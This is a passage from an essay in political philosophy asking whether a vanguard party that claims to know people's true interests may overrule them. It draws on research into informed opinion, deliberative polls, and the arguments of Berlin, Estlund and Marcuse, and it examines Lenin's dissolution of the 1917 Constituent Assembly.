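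Williams's example of an easy case is people who accept racist or sexist justifications of their own disadvantage. He thought such justifications were false or, by everyone's standards, irrelevant, and that it was easy to see why advantaged people would accept them. But this case is easy largely because we already know that the justification is bad, whereas in the case of the revolution people disagree about that.

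We can still investigate how much of the approval comes from the party's control. For example, if only 50% of young people in a border region who grew up listening to foreign radio approve, the schools and newspapers probably account for much of the higher approval elsewhere. Researchers could also show people what the textbooks left out and see whether they change their minds. The best test would be to ask again after the party had lost power, which became possible in the countries where communist rule ended.

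Some philosophers doubt that Williams could justify his critical theory principle. He wanted to derive standards for governments from politics itself, without starting from a moral theory, and Aytac (2022) argues in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* that the principle is in tension with that aim. This is a serious problem for Williams's wider theory, but it matters less here because the survey in the example fails by ordinary standards of evidence.

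Later agreement has two further weaknesses, even if the party has manipulated nobody. The party overruled the strikers, but the people who approve twenty-five years later are mostly their children. Some of the strikers may have died in the fighting or left the country, and those who lost the most are the least likely to be in the survey. The agreement also comes too late to help the party decide whether to break the strike. At that point the party has only its own prediction that people will one day be grateful, and it needs other evidence for that prediction.

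### Enlightened preferences

Political scientists have tried to estimate people's *enlightened preferences*, meaning what they would prefer if they were as well informed as the best informed people like them, without changing anything about the people themselves. Some researchers have also used the idea to define interests. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, a 2003 book by Scott Althaus, quotes Jane Mansbridge's definition of interests as "the preferences that people would have if their information were perfect". For Mansbridge, perfect information includes what people would know in retrospect if they could live out the consequences of each option before choosing.

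No survey can measure that, so researchers use something simpler. Suppose they ask 1,000 people in the factory's town whether the government should take over the factories, and also give them a short quiz about politics:

| Group | Number of people | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Manual workers, low score | 500 | 200 (40%) |
| Manual workers, high score | 100 | 55 (55%) |
| Office workers, low score | 200 | 60 (30%) |
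| Office workers, high score | 200 | 40 (20%) |

Altogether 355 people, or 35.5%, are in favour. Among the 300 high scorers, 95 are in favour, or about 32%, but this group is unrepresentative because two thirds of them work in offices, while most of the town does manual work. The researchers therefore assume that every manual worker would, if informed, think like the high-scoring manual workers, and every office worker like the high-scoring office workers. Support would then come from 55% of the 600 manual workers and 20% of the 400 office workers, or 410 people in all, which puts the town's enlightened support at 41%.

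Real studies do this with a statistical model that accounts for many characteristics at once, such as age, income, race and religion. In *Uninformed votes* (1996), Larry Bartels applied the method to surveys from the six American presidential elections between 1972 and 1992. He measured knowledge by interviewers' ratings of how well informed each person seemed.

Bartels was testing the theory that voters who know little can use shortcuts to vote as if they knew a lot. In 1976, for example, President Gerald Ford tried to eat a tamale without taking off the husk. The political scientist Samuel Popkin suggested that this gave Mexican American voters good reason to be suspicious of him. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels replied that neither he nor Popkin had any idea whether those voters would have been right to conclude that Ford cared less about them than his rival Ronald Reagan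 did.

He found that a voter's probability of choosing a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points, on average, from what it would have been with full information. People's actual choices were about halfway between fully informed votes and coin flips. Many of the errors cancelled out across the electorate, but not all. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better.

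Studies elsewhere have found effects of a similar size. Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Political Knowledge*, reports an average effect of 2.3 points across parties in six Canadian elections, one of which would probably have turned out differently if voters had been better informed. In six Swedish elections, right-wing parties would have gained an average of 2.7 points, and two results would probably have changed. In elections to the European Parliament in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, the average effect was 3.5 points.

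Althaus extended the method from votes to opinions about policy, beginning in 1998 with questions from the 1988 and 1992 American election surveys. Ahlstrom-Vij summarises the results of Althaus's 2003 book. The gap between actual and fully informed opinion averaged 6.5 points per question, quite often enough to change which side appeared to have more support. Informed opinion was less conservative on social, environmental and equal rights issues, but more conservative on morality and the proper limits of government. On foreign policy, it was more dovish and more in favour of involvement abroad.

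### What the estimates assume

Researchers have tried to measure what people would want if they were better informed, which a vanguard merely asserts. Their estimates depend on strong assumptions, including that they have measured the right kind of knowledge. In these studies, a "fully informed" person is usually someone with a perfect score on a quiz. Ahlstrom-Vij used a survey of 30,842 people to estimate that full information would have changed support for remaining in the European Union by 4.3 points in Britain's 2016 referendum. The survey's knowledge scale had four true-or-false questions, and someone could answer them all correctly while knowing very little about trade.

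The political scientist Arthur Lupia complained that such quizzes reflect the worldview of academics, journalists and political insiders, and that voters may not need the facts they test. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that a quiz works like a medical test. People who follow politics tend to know that the House of Commons has more than 100 members, even though knowing this does not make anyone a competent voter.

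This is a good defence of the quiz as a way to find informed people, but it makes the estimates harder to interpret. If the facts in the quiz are only signs of being informed, teaching them to everyone would change little. The researchers have to imagine everyone becoming like people who follow politics, who may differ from their neighbours in personality, values and whom they talk to. In the example, perhaps the 100 high-scoring manual workers learned about politics because they were already union activists who favoured public ownership. If so, the other 500 could learn everything the activists know and still be only 40% in favour.

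Knowing more may also make people worse at weighing evidence. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, using a 17-question test, argued that politically knowledgeable people are more prone to bias because they know more that they can use against arguments they dislike. Ahlstrom-Vij responds that some dogmatism can protect people in an environment full of lies. That may be so, but then a well-informed partisan's views depend partly on which side he was already on.

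For a vanguard, the method's most important limitation is that the best informed people live in the same society as everyone else. If ideology has misled them too, the method will not detect it. The party could reasonably reject an unwelcome estimate for this reason, but it would then give up its evidence from people who already know more and would have to find out what happens when people learn something new.

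### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin devised *deliberative polling* to find out what people would want if they were better informed. Organisers question a random sample of the public, then give them balanced briefing materials. The participants meet to discuss the issues in small groups and put questions to experts, and then answer the original questions again. According to Salon's *Civil discourse over "civil war"* (2019), organisers had used the method more than 100 times around the world.

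Stanford's *America in One Room* describes the poll of the same name, one of the most ambitious of its kind. A sample of 523 registered voters from around the country met from 19 to 22 September 2019 and filled in the same detailed questionnaire before and after. The research organisation NORC had polled people beforehand to identify the issues. A control group answered the questions without attending, so the researchers could separate the effects of the weekend from those of the news.

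Fishkin told Salon that the control group hardly changed its views on the issues, while the participants "changed dramatically". In their published analysis of five major issues, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report large changes in participants' policy views, which brought Democrats and Republicans closer together. They also became much less hostile to each other. Some earlier research implied that discussion would instead push the two sides further apart.

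Participants "ultimately went back to their old views", according to PolicyEd, a teaching site that presents the experiment to students. But Lerner, Siu and Bradburn, in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), found that about a year later participants differed significantly from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they actually voted. They attribute this to the participants' greater engagement with politics.

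When a participant changes his mind over the weekend and later changes it back, it is hard to say which opinion was the informed one. He may have understood the issues clearly by Sunday afternoon, then gone home to the television channels and friends that had misled him before. It is also possible that the pleasant company of strangers swayed him and that he thought more clearly afterwards. Anyone who wants to know what people would think with better information has to choose between these explanations, and the questionnaires alone don't provide enough evidence to do so.

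The experiment also did not isolate the effect of information. Participants met people they disagreed with, in what Stanford calls a "respectful environment", and any of this might have changed their minds. Comparison with the control group can rule out outside events as the cause, but not the influence of other participants. Organisers also influence the result by choosing the briefing materials and the experts, so the poll's fairness depends on those choices.

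Organisers have since moved the method online. NORC's *America in One Room* describes a 2021 discussion of climate and energy among more than 900 Americans, which produced a similar convergence of opinion, and a 2023 discussion of democratic reform with more than 580 voters. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, asks whether automated deliberation could spread the benefits to many more people. Automation would make the method much cheaper, but whoever controls the software could also use it to persuade.

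Statistical estimates and deliberative polls have different weaknesses, so it is useful to try both on the same people. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, did this and found with both methods that political awareness strongly affects preferences across a range of prominent policy areas. So vanguards are right that what people say they want depends partly on what they know.

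### How far opinions move, and which way

Vanguards have predicted much larger changes than these studies have found. Suppose 50 of 1,000 strikers want a revolution. Opinion would have to shift by more than 45 percentage points for a majority to want one. Althaus estimated an average gap of 6.5 points, and Bartels's estimates for whole electorates were smaller. The shifts in "America in One Room" were large by the standards of opinion research, but they brought supporters of two established parties closer together, and many of the shifts faded.

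The direction of the changes is just as awkward for a Marxist vanguard. Lenin expected workers who understood their situation to become socialists. In the election studies, more information would have reduced the Democrats' vote in the United States and helped the right in Sweden. In Althaus's results, the direction varied by issue. These findings offer little support to Qutb's followers either, since people who learn more about politics don't appear to converge on any single doctrine.

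These comparisons are limited because none of the studies measured whether people wanted a revolution, and nearly all the evidence comes from rich democracies where anyone could read a socialist newspaper. Russian peasants in 1917, most of whom had far less access to political information, might have changed their minds much more if they had been better informed.

A party could poll strikers at the engine factory to find out what they would want if they were better informed. It could choose 200 of them by lot and invite half to spend a week hearing the party's case for revolution, the employer's case against it and the union's case for settling. Those hundred could question all three, visit a worker-run factory, and then answer the poll in secret. The other hundred would answer the same questions without attending. The party should say in advance what result would change its mind, and ask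 everyone again a year later.

If support for revolution rose from 5% to 9% among the strikers who attended and stayed at 5% among the rest, the party would have good evidence that it was wrong about these strikers. If support among those who attended rose to 60% and was still that high a year later, the party would have much better evidence for its claim than any vanguard has had from theory alone. It would also know how to persuade the other strikers, since it could offer them the same week.

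## From knowing people's interests to overruling them

Suppose the party runs its poll at the engine factory and turns out to be right that a revolution would be good for the strikers, and that nearly all of them would want one after a week of hearing the arguments. Most have not spent a week hearing them, and the strikers vote to accept the employer's offer of a 10% raise. The party could try to change their minds, or it could wreck the settlement and start the revolution for them.

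The discussion so far has covered whether a vanguard knows people's true interests, as it claims. The fifth step of the argument concerns what it may do if it knows them.

### Berlin and the "real" self

Isaiah Berlin, in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1958 and republished in 1969, argued that defenders of authoritarian rule often avoid this question by denying that they overrule anybody. He distinguished negative freedom, which is the absence of interference by other people, from positive freedom, which is being one's own master. He thought positive freedom was a genuine ideal, but that people had gradually turned it into an excuse for despotism. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

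1. Divide the self in two. A man who drinks more than he would like may feel that his craving controls him, and that his real self is the part that wants to stop.
2. Identify the real self with something larger than the person, such as a class, a church or a nation, or with the doctrine that supposedly expresses its purpose.
3. Claim that this real self already wants what the leaders want, even if the person consciously resists it.
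4. Conclude that forcing him to comply is not coercion, because he is only obeying himself.

The first move is often harmless. Someone who puts her alarm clock across the room has divided herself in much the same way. The second can be harmless too, as when a union member thinks of the union's decisions as his own and goes along with ballots he has lost. The second move goes wrong when leaders treat a group as if it were one person. A man who refuses himself a drink is the one who goes without and the one who benefits, but when a party disciplines a class, the people who give the orders are not the ones who may be shot.

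Berlin's main target was the third move, which he called a "monstrous impersonation". It confuses what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses. Although the strikers would vote for revolution if they were better informed, it doesn't follow that they have chosen it by voting for the raise.

Berlin allowed that it can be justifiable to coerce people for their own good, toward goals such as justice or public health that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. He even thought this might increase their freedom in the long run. In a 1962 television interview, reproduced on an Oxford web page also called *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he said there were adequate reasons for curtailing freedom, but that curtailing it "isn't the same as freedom".

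So Berlin's argument shows that blocking the settlement would be coercion, which the party has to justify, but leaves open whether the party may do it. This matters in practice because someone who admits to using force has a reason to use as little as possible and to look for alternatives, unlike someone who thinks he is setting people free.

Berlin also tried to explain why well-meaning rulers find the fourth move convincing. They assume that every political question has one correct answer, and that all rational people would accept it. A ruler who believes this and has thought hard about a law will infer that anyone who objects is being irrational, and that he can overrule them in the name of their own reason. Berlin doubted the assumption because he thought people's ends can conflict even when nobody is making a mistake. If he was right, a striker who prefers security to equality may be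 reasoning well.

### Estlund on experts and bosses

A party could accept everything Berlin said and argue more directly that it should decide because it knows what is good for the strikers and they do not.

David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), calls this the expert/boss fallacy. He divides the case for rule by the wise into three claims: that some political decisions are better than others by a standard independent of how people made them, that a few people know that standard better than the rest, and that their knowledge gives them authority over everyone else. By authority he means the power to put people under a moral duty by giving them an order. Estlund rejects only the third claim, and he replies to anyone who makes it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Many democrats try to resist the argument earlier, by denying that there are correct answers in politics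 or that anyone is an expert on them, but Estlund thinks both denials are implausible.

In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund said the question was not rhetorical, since he thought there could be legitimate bosses. He argued that knowledge doesn't make someone a boss without a further principle connecting the two.

His proposed principle makes this harder for a vanguard. He argues that nobody may rule others without a justification that every "qualified" point of view could accept. Some views, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule, do not qualify, but many mistaken views do. Even if the pope knew God's will directly, that would not justify coercing atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because a reasonable person can doubt that the pope has such knowledge. A reasonable striker can likewise doubt the party's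 expertise, and that doubt blocks the party's claim to rule even if the striker is mistaken.

Caplan was unconvinced, and wrote in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He had a point, since the majority that votes for the raise also binds the minority that wanted to hold out. Other critics have argued that Estlund's principle would rule out democracy too, because reasonable people can object to any form of government.

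Estlund thinks rule by the wise needs more justification than majority rule because it formally and permanently subjects some people to others. He agrees that majorities rule over minorities, but a worker who loses one vote may win the next. He claims that democracy tends to produce better decisions than chance, and that no better method would be acceptable to all qualified points of view. He doesn't defend voting merely because it is fair, since flipping a coin would be just as fair and nobody wants to be governed that way.

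A lot depends on which views are qualified, and Estlund deliberately leaves much of that open. A party might say that workers influenced by ideology don't qualify. But Estlund counts many mistaken views as qualified, so the party would have to show that something is wrong with the strikers' judgement besides their disagreement with the party.

The philosopher Jason Brennan avoids the fallacy in another way, in a reply to Estlund quoted in Caplan's blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. He argues that uninformed and irrational people should not have power over others, which is different from saying that experts are entitled to it. This is a serious argument about elections, where one person's ignorance can harm everybody. It gives a vanguard less support, because someone who is unfit to rule others may still be fit to decide whether to go back to work.

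### Doctors, children and emergencies

We sometimes obey people because they know more than we do, and occasionally let them use force. If a vanguard's case were like these, Estlund's objection would be much weaker.

Estlund points out that a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent, not from her expertise, which explains why we would be wise to consent. A patient can refuse one procedure, ask for a second opinion or change doctors. The strikers could give the party a similar role by electing it to negotiate for them, and dismiss it if they disliked the results, but in this case they have given it no such role.

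Parents may overrule children without their consent, and the German philosopher Fichte, whom Berlin discusses, thought the state could treat adults the same way. He reasoned that children cannot understand why they have to go to school, and most adults cannot yet understand the laws that will make them rational, so the state may compel both and expect them to see the reasons later. But childhood ends at a fixed age, whether or not the child has come to agree with her parents. If the party decides when workers are mature enough to choose, and takes their disagreement as a sign that they are not, they might never be allowed to choose.

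Emergencies are the strongest counterexample. Mill imagined a man about to step onto a bridge that others know to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill wrote, they may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge might hold, Mill added, they should warn him and let him go, since only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk.

A party isn't justified in ignoring the strikers' vote on the grounds that a revolution is an emergency and the government may not be weak for long. Lack of time can excuse failing to ask people what they want, but the strikers have already answered. Unlike the man on the bridge, who has not heard the warning, they have heard the party's case, if only briefly, and voted against it. A revolution is also more like Mill's dangerous bridge than his collapsing one, because even a party that is right about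 the strikers' interests is asking them to risk their lives.

Estlund considers a different emergency, in which someone is drowning at sea and one person is well placed to organise a rescue. If she tells you to pull on a rope, you should pull, even though you never agreed to take orders from her. His explanation, which he calls normative consent, is that you would have been wrong to refuse if she had asked for your agreement, and you can't escape a duty by wrongly refusing to accept it.

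This is probably the part of Estlund's theory that a vanguard could best use. The party could say that workers have a duty to help end a great injustice and would be wrong to refuse the party's leadership. But Estlund remarks that building a temple to the true god might be enormously valuable without obliging anyone to take orders from the builders. More importantly, he holds that normative consent can create a duty to obey without permitting anyone to enforce it. If you refuse to pull the rope, you act wrongly, but it doesn't follow that the rescuer may beat you until you pull.

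### Having the last word

If the strikers chose the raise because ideology misled them, why should their choice count for so much? David Enoch answers by distinguishing two parts of autonomy, *non-alienation* (living by your own deep commitments) and *sovereignty* (having the last word about what happens in your life).

Non-alienation and sovereignty usually go together, because people who have the last word tend to choose what they care about, but a person can have one without the other. Suppose a striker has always believed in equality and wants a revolution, but on the day of the vote he loses his nerve and accepts the raise. If the party ignored his vote, it would make him less alienated, in Enoch's terms, by bringing his life closer to his own commitments, but also less sovereign, by taking a decision away from him.

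Enoch applies the distinction to the woman who starves herself for her husband and sons. Her non-alienation is diminished because the commitment she lives by came from injustice. But her sovereignty may be intact, and stopping her might violate it. He makes a similar point about the Mormon wives whom Mill discussed in *On Liberty*. Such a woman might reply that she wants outsiders to stay out of her marriage and isn't interested in a philosopher's view of which values her choices express.

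Enoch criticises Mill for treating the women's consent as settling the matter, without asking how their society had shaped their wants. Accepting oppression does not make it just, any more than handing a wallet to a robber makes him its rightful owner.

The strikers' acceptance of the raise can therefore fail to justify the employer's conduct and still count against the party's, even if ideology influenced both their "yes" to the employer and their "no" to the party. Deception can invalidate consent without giving anyone permission to override a refusal. If a patient signs a form because her surgeon lied to her, her consent is invalid and he may not operate. If she instead refuses because of another surgeon's lies, her own surgeon should correct them and ask again, but he still may not operate until she agrees.

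Enoch expressly rejects the claim, which a vanguard might make, that the oppressed are like unconscious or delirious patients, for whom we do let others decide. On his account, an oppressed person is still fully an agent, and the fault usually lies with her circumstances or with those who created them.

People's right to decide for themselves still has limits. Seat belt laws override drivers' choices, and most of us accept them because they save many lives with little inconvenience. But a driver who dislikes wearing a seat belt can still decide where to go. A party that imposes a revolution takes over decisions about people's work, property and safety, and probably about who will govern them next.

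### Acting for someone's ideal self

Defenders of the party might reply that it imposes nothing foreign on the strikers, since it only gives them what they themselves would want. A distinction from medical ethics helps to assess this reply. *Internal paternalism* corrects a person's choice by a standard drawn from that person's own values, either the ones they really hold or the ones they would hold under better conditions. *External paternalism* uses somebody else's standard.

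Giving blood to a Jehovah's Witness against his will, because most people think his religion is mistaken, is external paternalism. In an example of internal paternalism, Mr. R., a forty-two-year-old father of three, breaks his neck in a riding competition. He is paralysed and will need a ventilator for life. A few days later, he asks the doctors to disconnect it. But two years earlier he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern argues that the trauma has distorted his identity and that the hospital should not yet grant his request.

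The intern's argument is better than the other doctor's because it appeals to what Mr. R. has cared about most, but it is still an argument for paternalism. Mr. R. can make decisions and has made one, and the intern wants, for Mr. R.'s own good, to prevent him from acting on it. His earlier values may help to justify this, but they don't change his request to die. Berlin's point applies here too, even though the paternalist may well be right.

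The justification also has limits. It is strongest if Mr. R. could come to agree by thinking the matter over, so the hospital should preserve his ability to do so. If he talks the decision through over a long period and still wants to die, the justification no longer applies, and his doctors should accept that this may be what he really values.

The party would have trouble meeting these conditions. Mr. R.'s wife can report what he said before the accident, but most of the strikers have never said that they wanted a revolution, so the party has to rely on what they would say after reflection. If discussion could lead them to want one, the party should allow it, which means keeping the newspapers open and the meetings free. If they would change their minds only after years of living under a new system, they can't recognise the party's standard as their own by thinking about it now. The party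 may still call that standard the strikers' own, but it would be treating them much as the doctor treats the Jehovah's Witness.

### Marcuse and the cost of leaving people alone

A powerful argument against always deferring to people's expressed will is that it rewards whoever manipulates them best. Suppose an employer has kept his workers ignorant for thirty years and taught them to be grateful. If we must respect whatever they now say they want, he benefits from having done this thoroughly, while a clumsier employer, whose workers resent him, would have to give up some of his power. Berlin himself saw this problem. He wrote that if freedom were only the ability to do what one wishes, a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to want the life he had designed for them.

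Leaving people alone can also harm others. The woman who starves herself may teach her daughters to do the same. If the strikers settle, workers elsewhere may lose their best chance of a decent life. And the state uses force as well as the party, since the police will protect the factory if the strikers try to take it over.

The German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse, a member of the Frankfurt School, took this case further than most. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he argued that rich industrial societies keep people content by giving them needs, such as for consumer goods and entertainment, that bind them to the system that satisfies them. He held that individuals must ultimately decide for themselves which of their needs are true, but only once they are free to give their own answer. This is circular, because people need better institutions to think freely but won't create those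 institutions until they think freely.

One proposed solution is an *educational dictatorship*, or rule by those who know the good until everyone else has learned to judge for themselves. Marcuse thought this idea was easy to mock but hard to refute, because its defenders at least admit that people's circumstances can prevent them from governing themselves. But he thought they could not answer the old question of who educates the educators, or prove that the educators possess the good. In *Eros and Civilization* (1955), he had already called the idea obsolete, arguing that an elite no longer had a monopoly on knowing how to create a humane life for everyone.

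Marcuse returned to the question in his essay *Repressive Tolerance* (1965), which proposed withdrawing toleration from right-wing movements. He said that everyone who had learned to think rationally and autonomously was qualified to make such decisions. Even this democratic-sounding answer requires somebody to identify these people, and a party will be tempted to choose those who agree with it. In a 1968 postscript, he denied that the alternative to existing democracy was rule by an elite, however intelligent, and called for a struggle for real democracy. The most sympathetic modern treatment of educational dictatorship therefore never identified anyone fit to exercise it.

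The argument about entrenched injustice still holds despite Marcuse's difficulty, but it gives us good reason only to act against the people who do the manipulating, which is more limited than a vanguard's rule. Governments that abolished slavery didn't first ask enslaved people to vote on it, and it would be absurd to object that some of them might have said they were content. Abolition took away the masters' power and left the freed people to decide what to do next, at least in principle. A party could similarly demand free schools, independent newspapers and protection for workers who speak out, but it would take the masters' place if it used its victory to make the workers' decisions for them.

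### Haslanger's dilemma and Gilabert's answer

Someone still has to criticize the old order by some standard, and the philosopher Sally Haslanger, whom Gilabert quotes, describes a dilemma in choosing one. Critics who judge a society by values from outside it risk paternalism or even despotism, while those who rely on values its members already hold may be unable to break the hold of ideology, which has influenced those values too.

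The second half of the dilemma is real but easy to overstate. Gilabert gives the example of a society that tells people to base their self-esteem on beating others in competition. A critic who accepts that self-esteem matters can point out that every winner needs losers, so the arrangement can't work for everybody. But people could make their values consistent by deciding that losers deserve no self-esteem, and a critic who rejected that conclusion would need a standard other than consistency.

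Gilabert is willing to rely on a view of what is good for everyone, because he thinks the truth of a criticism is separate from whether the critic addresses people with respect. Critics become despotic through how they treat people, not by believing that some things are good for everyone. A critic can hold that degrading work is bad even for workers who don't mind it, and still offer this to them as a proposal to discuss as equals. In Gilabert's view, philosophers differ from other people only in having spent more time on questions that everybody asks.

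He adds that self-determination is itself one of the goods critics should care about. People have a right to a say in how others promote their good, they often know best what is good for them, and taking part in the decision is valuable to them whatever the result. So he would give workers real opportunities for better work but would not force them to take it. Even if the party is right that a revolution would be good for the strikers, imposing it would deprive them of part of that good.

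This is a convincing reply to the charge of despotism. It does less to show that criticism will succeed, and Gilabert concedes that being effective remains a challenge. He also makes an exception for cases where powerful oppressors refuse to deliberate and obstruct democratic change. Critics may then have to act more strategically, though they should still aim to create conditions in which everyone, including the oppressors, can deliberate. The exception applies to dealings with an employer who won't negotiate, not with workers who have listened and disagreed, though a party might stretch it a long way.

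On Gilabert's view, the party at the engine factory could publish its poll results, pay for more strikers to attend the hearings and help some of them set up their own workshop. If most of the strikers still wanted the raise, the party would have to let them take it, even though, on our starting assumption, they would be making a mistake.

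## Russia, 1917 to 1921: voters, soviets and strikers overruled

In November 1917, the Bolsheviks seized power in Petrograd, then Russia's capital. Less than three weeks later, the country began voting in an election that the Bolsheviks lost. Over the next three years, they repeatedly had to decide what to do when the people they claimed to speak for disagreed with them. They usually explained their decisions in print, and these explanations show how much they relied on the claim to know the people's true interests.

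### The Constituent Assembly election

Voters were choosing a Constituent Assembly, which would write a constitution and settle questions such as who should own the land. The Bolsheviks had criticized the Provisional Government, which ruled after the tsar fell, for delaying the election. When they overthrew it, they called their own government provisional too, until the Assembly could meet.

About 42 million people voted. According to Siegelbaum's *Constituent Assembly*, about half the votes went to the Socialist-Revolutionaries (SRs), a party supported mainly by peasants. The Bolsheviks won about 24% and the liberal Cadets 5%. The rest went to the Mensheviks (the Bolsheviks' more moderate Marxist rivals), national minority parties and others.

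Lenin (1919) gave somewhat different figures. He took them from an SR writer's survey of 54 of the 79 constituencies, so they cover only part of the country:

| Lenin's grouping | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bolsheviks | 9.02 million | 25% |
| SRs, Mensheviks and similar parties | 22.62 million | 62% |
| Cadets and other parties he called landowning or bourgeois | 4.62 million | 13% |

On either set of figures, most people voted for some kind of socialist, so the Bolsheviks could hardly say that voters had chosen capitalism. The Bolsheviks beat the SRs in the largest cities, by 45% to 16% in Petrograd and 50% to 8% in Moscow. In the farming region around the Volga, they lost to the SRs by 16% to 70%. They therefore had good evidence that urban workers supported them, but not that the country did.

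The Assembly met on 18 January 1918. The deputies voted 237 to 136 against adopting a Bolshevik declaration that endorsed the new government and its main decrees, and the Bolsheviks and their allies walked out. The remaining deputies passed a land law before the guards told them to leave. The next day, armed guards kept them from returning.

### Lenin's case against the result

Lenin (1917) had published his reasons in *Theses On The Constituent Assembly* three weeks before the Assembly met. Some of his nineteen points are ordinary complaints about a faulty ballot. The SRs had drawn up joint lists of candidates in October and then split. Their right wing opposed the Bolshevik seizure of power, and their left wing supported it and later joined the government. A peasant who voted for the SRs could not choose between the two wings.

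This was a reasonable complaint. Cliff notes in his sympathetic biography *Lenin 3* that Oliver Radkey, a historian with no liking for the Bolsheviks, agreed with Lenin about the lists. But it is unclear whether separate lists would have changed the outcome. The SRs had about half the votes and the Bolsheviks a quarter, so the Bolsheviks and Left SRs would have had a majority only if more than half of the SRs' voters preferred the left wing.

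Lenin also argued that the election came too early. He said most voters could not yet know the "full scope and significance" of a revolution that had only just begun, and they had not yet seen how the new government would pursue peace. This is a claim about what people would want if they were better informed, and it may have been true of many villages.

If the lists were misleading and the voters uninformed, the obvious remedy was another election with better lists, and Lenin called for one. But he also demanded that the Assembly unreservedly accept the new government and its policies on peace, land and workers' control of factories, which were among the main questions people had elected it to decide. A new election on these terms could have changed the deputies but not the policies. If the Assembly refused, Lenin wrote, the government would settle the matter by revolutionary means.

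He also argued that the *soviets*, councils elected by workers, soldiers and peasants, were a higher form of democracy than a parliament. This argument has some merit, since voters were supposed to be able to recall their delegates at any time. But representation in the soviets was less equal. *The Soviets* (Anweiler, 1974) describes the rules in the constitution of July 1918, which followed the practice of 1917. They excluded employers, merchants and clergy, and gave towns one delegate to the national congress per 25,000 voters and provinces one per 125,000 inhabitants. If half of those inhabitants could vote, a townsman's vote counted two and a half times as much as a villager's.

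Lenin's support for the soviets depended on what they decided. The philosopher Peter Hallward quotes an editorial from the spring of 1917 in which Lenin favoured giving them power only when they "adopt our policy".

Lenin's most important claim, in the sixteenth thesis, was that the interests of the revolution stood higher than the Assembly's formal rights, and would do so even if the electoral law had no defects. Twelve days before the theses appeared, he had told the soviets' leading body much the same, saying that the people's interests "are superior to the interests of a democratic institution" (Lenin, 1917, *Meeting Of The All-Russia Central Executive Committee*). This reasoning would allow the party to set aside the result of even a perfect election. It is the fifth step of the argument for a vanguard, and Lenin asserted it without explaining why knowing people's interests would entitle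 the party to enforce them.

After the guards closed the Assembly, Lenin (1918) said in *Speech On The Dissolution Of The Constituent Assembly* that the people had "not yet fully" understood the revolution, and also that the Bolsheviks had carried out the people's will. People can want something without understanding all its consequences, but most voters had just supported other parties, so Lenin must have meant a will that they had not expressed at the polls. Berlin later called substituting such a will for people's expressed wishes a monstrous impersonation.

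### Could later experience justify it?

Lenin developed the argument in 1919, writing that capitalism keeps working people frightened, divided and ignorant, and that it is therefore an illusion to think they can settle such questions "merely by voting". He argued that the workers' party should take power first and then win over the majority by meeting its needs. He claimed that the industrial working class expressed "the real interests of the overwhelming majority of the working people", and that this majority would come to see this only through experience.

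He had some evidence. Immediately after seizing power, the Bolsheviks issued a decree giving the landlords' land to the peasants. Lenin said they had copied it word for word from peasants' demands published in an SR newspaper. Anweiler thinks such measures help to explain why so few people protested when the Assembly closed, since the government had already acted on the two questions they cared about most, land and peace. The Bolsheviks did what peasants had asked for on land but overruled them about who should govern, which would matter as soon as the peasants and the government disagreed.

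Lenin also pointed to the civil war between the Bolsheviks' Red Army and the Whites, anti-Bolshevik forces led mostly by former tsarist officers. He wrote that peasants in Siberia and the Urals had first turned to the White leader Admiral Kolchak, but revolted after living under his rule and welcomed the Red Army. This is good evidence that many of them came to prefer the Reds to the Whites, but not that they preferred the Reds to the SRs they had voted for, because by then neither army was offering them that choice.

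### Did Lenin discover the principle after losing?

The German Marxist Karl Kautsky, whom Lenin had once quoted with approval, wrote scathingly in *The Dictatorship of the Proletariat* that it was a pity the Bolsheviks had found out that soviets were superior only after they were in a minority in the Assembly. He also recalled a resolution of early December 1917 that let voters demand a new election in their district. If the SR lists had misled people, the Bolsheviks could have used this rule where it applied. Kautsky said they had forgotten it by the end of the month. That charge was unfair, because Lenin referred to the rule in his theses, though he attached his own conditions to it.

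Lenin answered in *The Proletarian Revolution and the Renegade Kautsky* that he had declared a soviet type of state superior on the day he reached Russia in April 1917, and that his party had adopted the same view that month. He was right about the dates, but the idea that democracy should give way to the revolution was older. Anweiler writes that at a congress in 1903 Plekhanov said the workers' interests might require restricting the vote and dissolving a "bad" parliament, and that Lenin agreed. Cliff recounts that right after taking power in 1917, Lenin wanted to postpone the election and revise the lists, but his colleagues thought this would look bad after their complaints about the Provisional Government.

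So Lenin did not invent the principle to excuse a defeat, but his party told the public something else. Five days before the voting began, Aleksei Rykov, a prominent Bolshevik, assured the Moscow soviet that the party would surrender power to the Assembly. At about the same time, another leading Bolshevik told a party committee in Petrograd that the party might have to disperse the Assembly with bayonets. Voters who believed Rykov did not know that the Bolsheviks would respect the result only if they approved of it.

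Lenin argued that the people had moved left since the elections. He cited the Bolshevik share of delegates at soviet congresses, which rose from 13% in June 1917 to 51% in November and 61% in January 1918. Workers and soldiers had clearly swung towards his party, but the November congress met before the Assembly election, so much of the swing had already happened when the Bolsheviks won only a quarter of the national vote. By Cliff's estimate, the November congress represented about twenty million people, fewer than half the number who voted for the Assembly.

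### Luxemburg's answer: vote again

Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-born revolutionary in Germany, was harder for the Bolsheviks to dismiss because she admired their revolution. Tempest's *Rosa Luxemburg and the democratic road to socialist revolution* describes her critique as an unfinished manuscript she wrote in prison in the summer of 1918. Friends published it in 1922, after her death.

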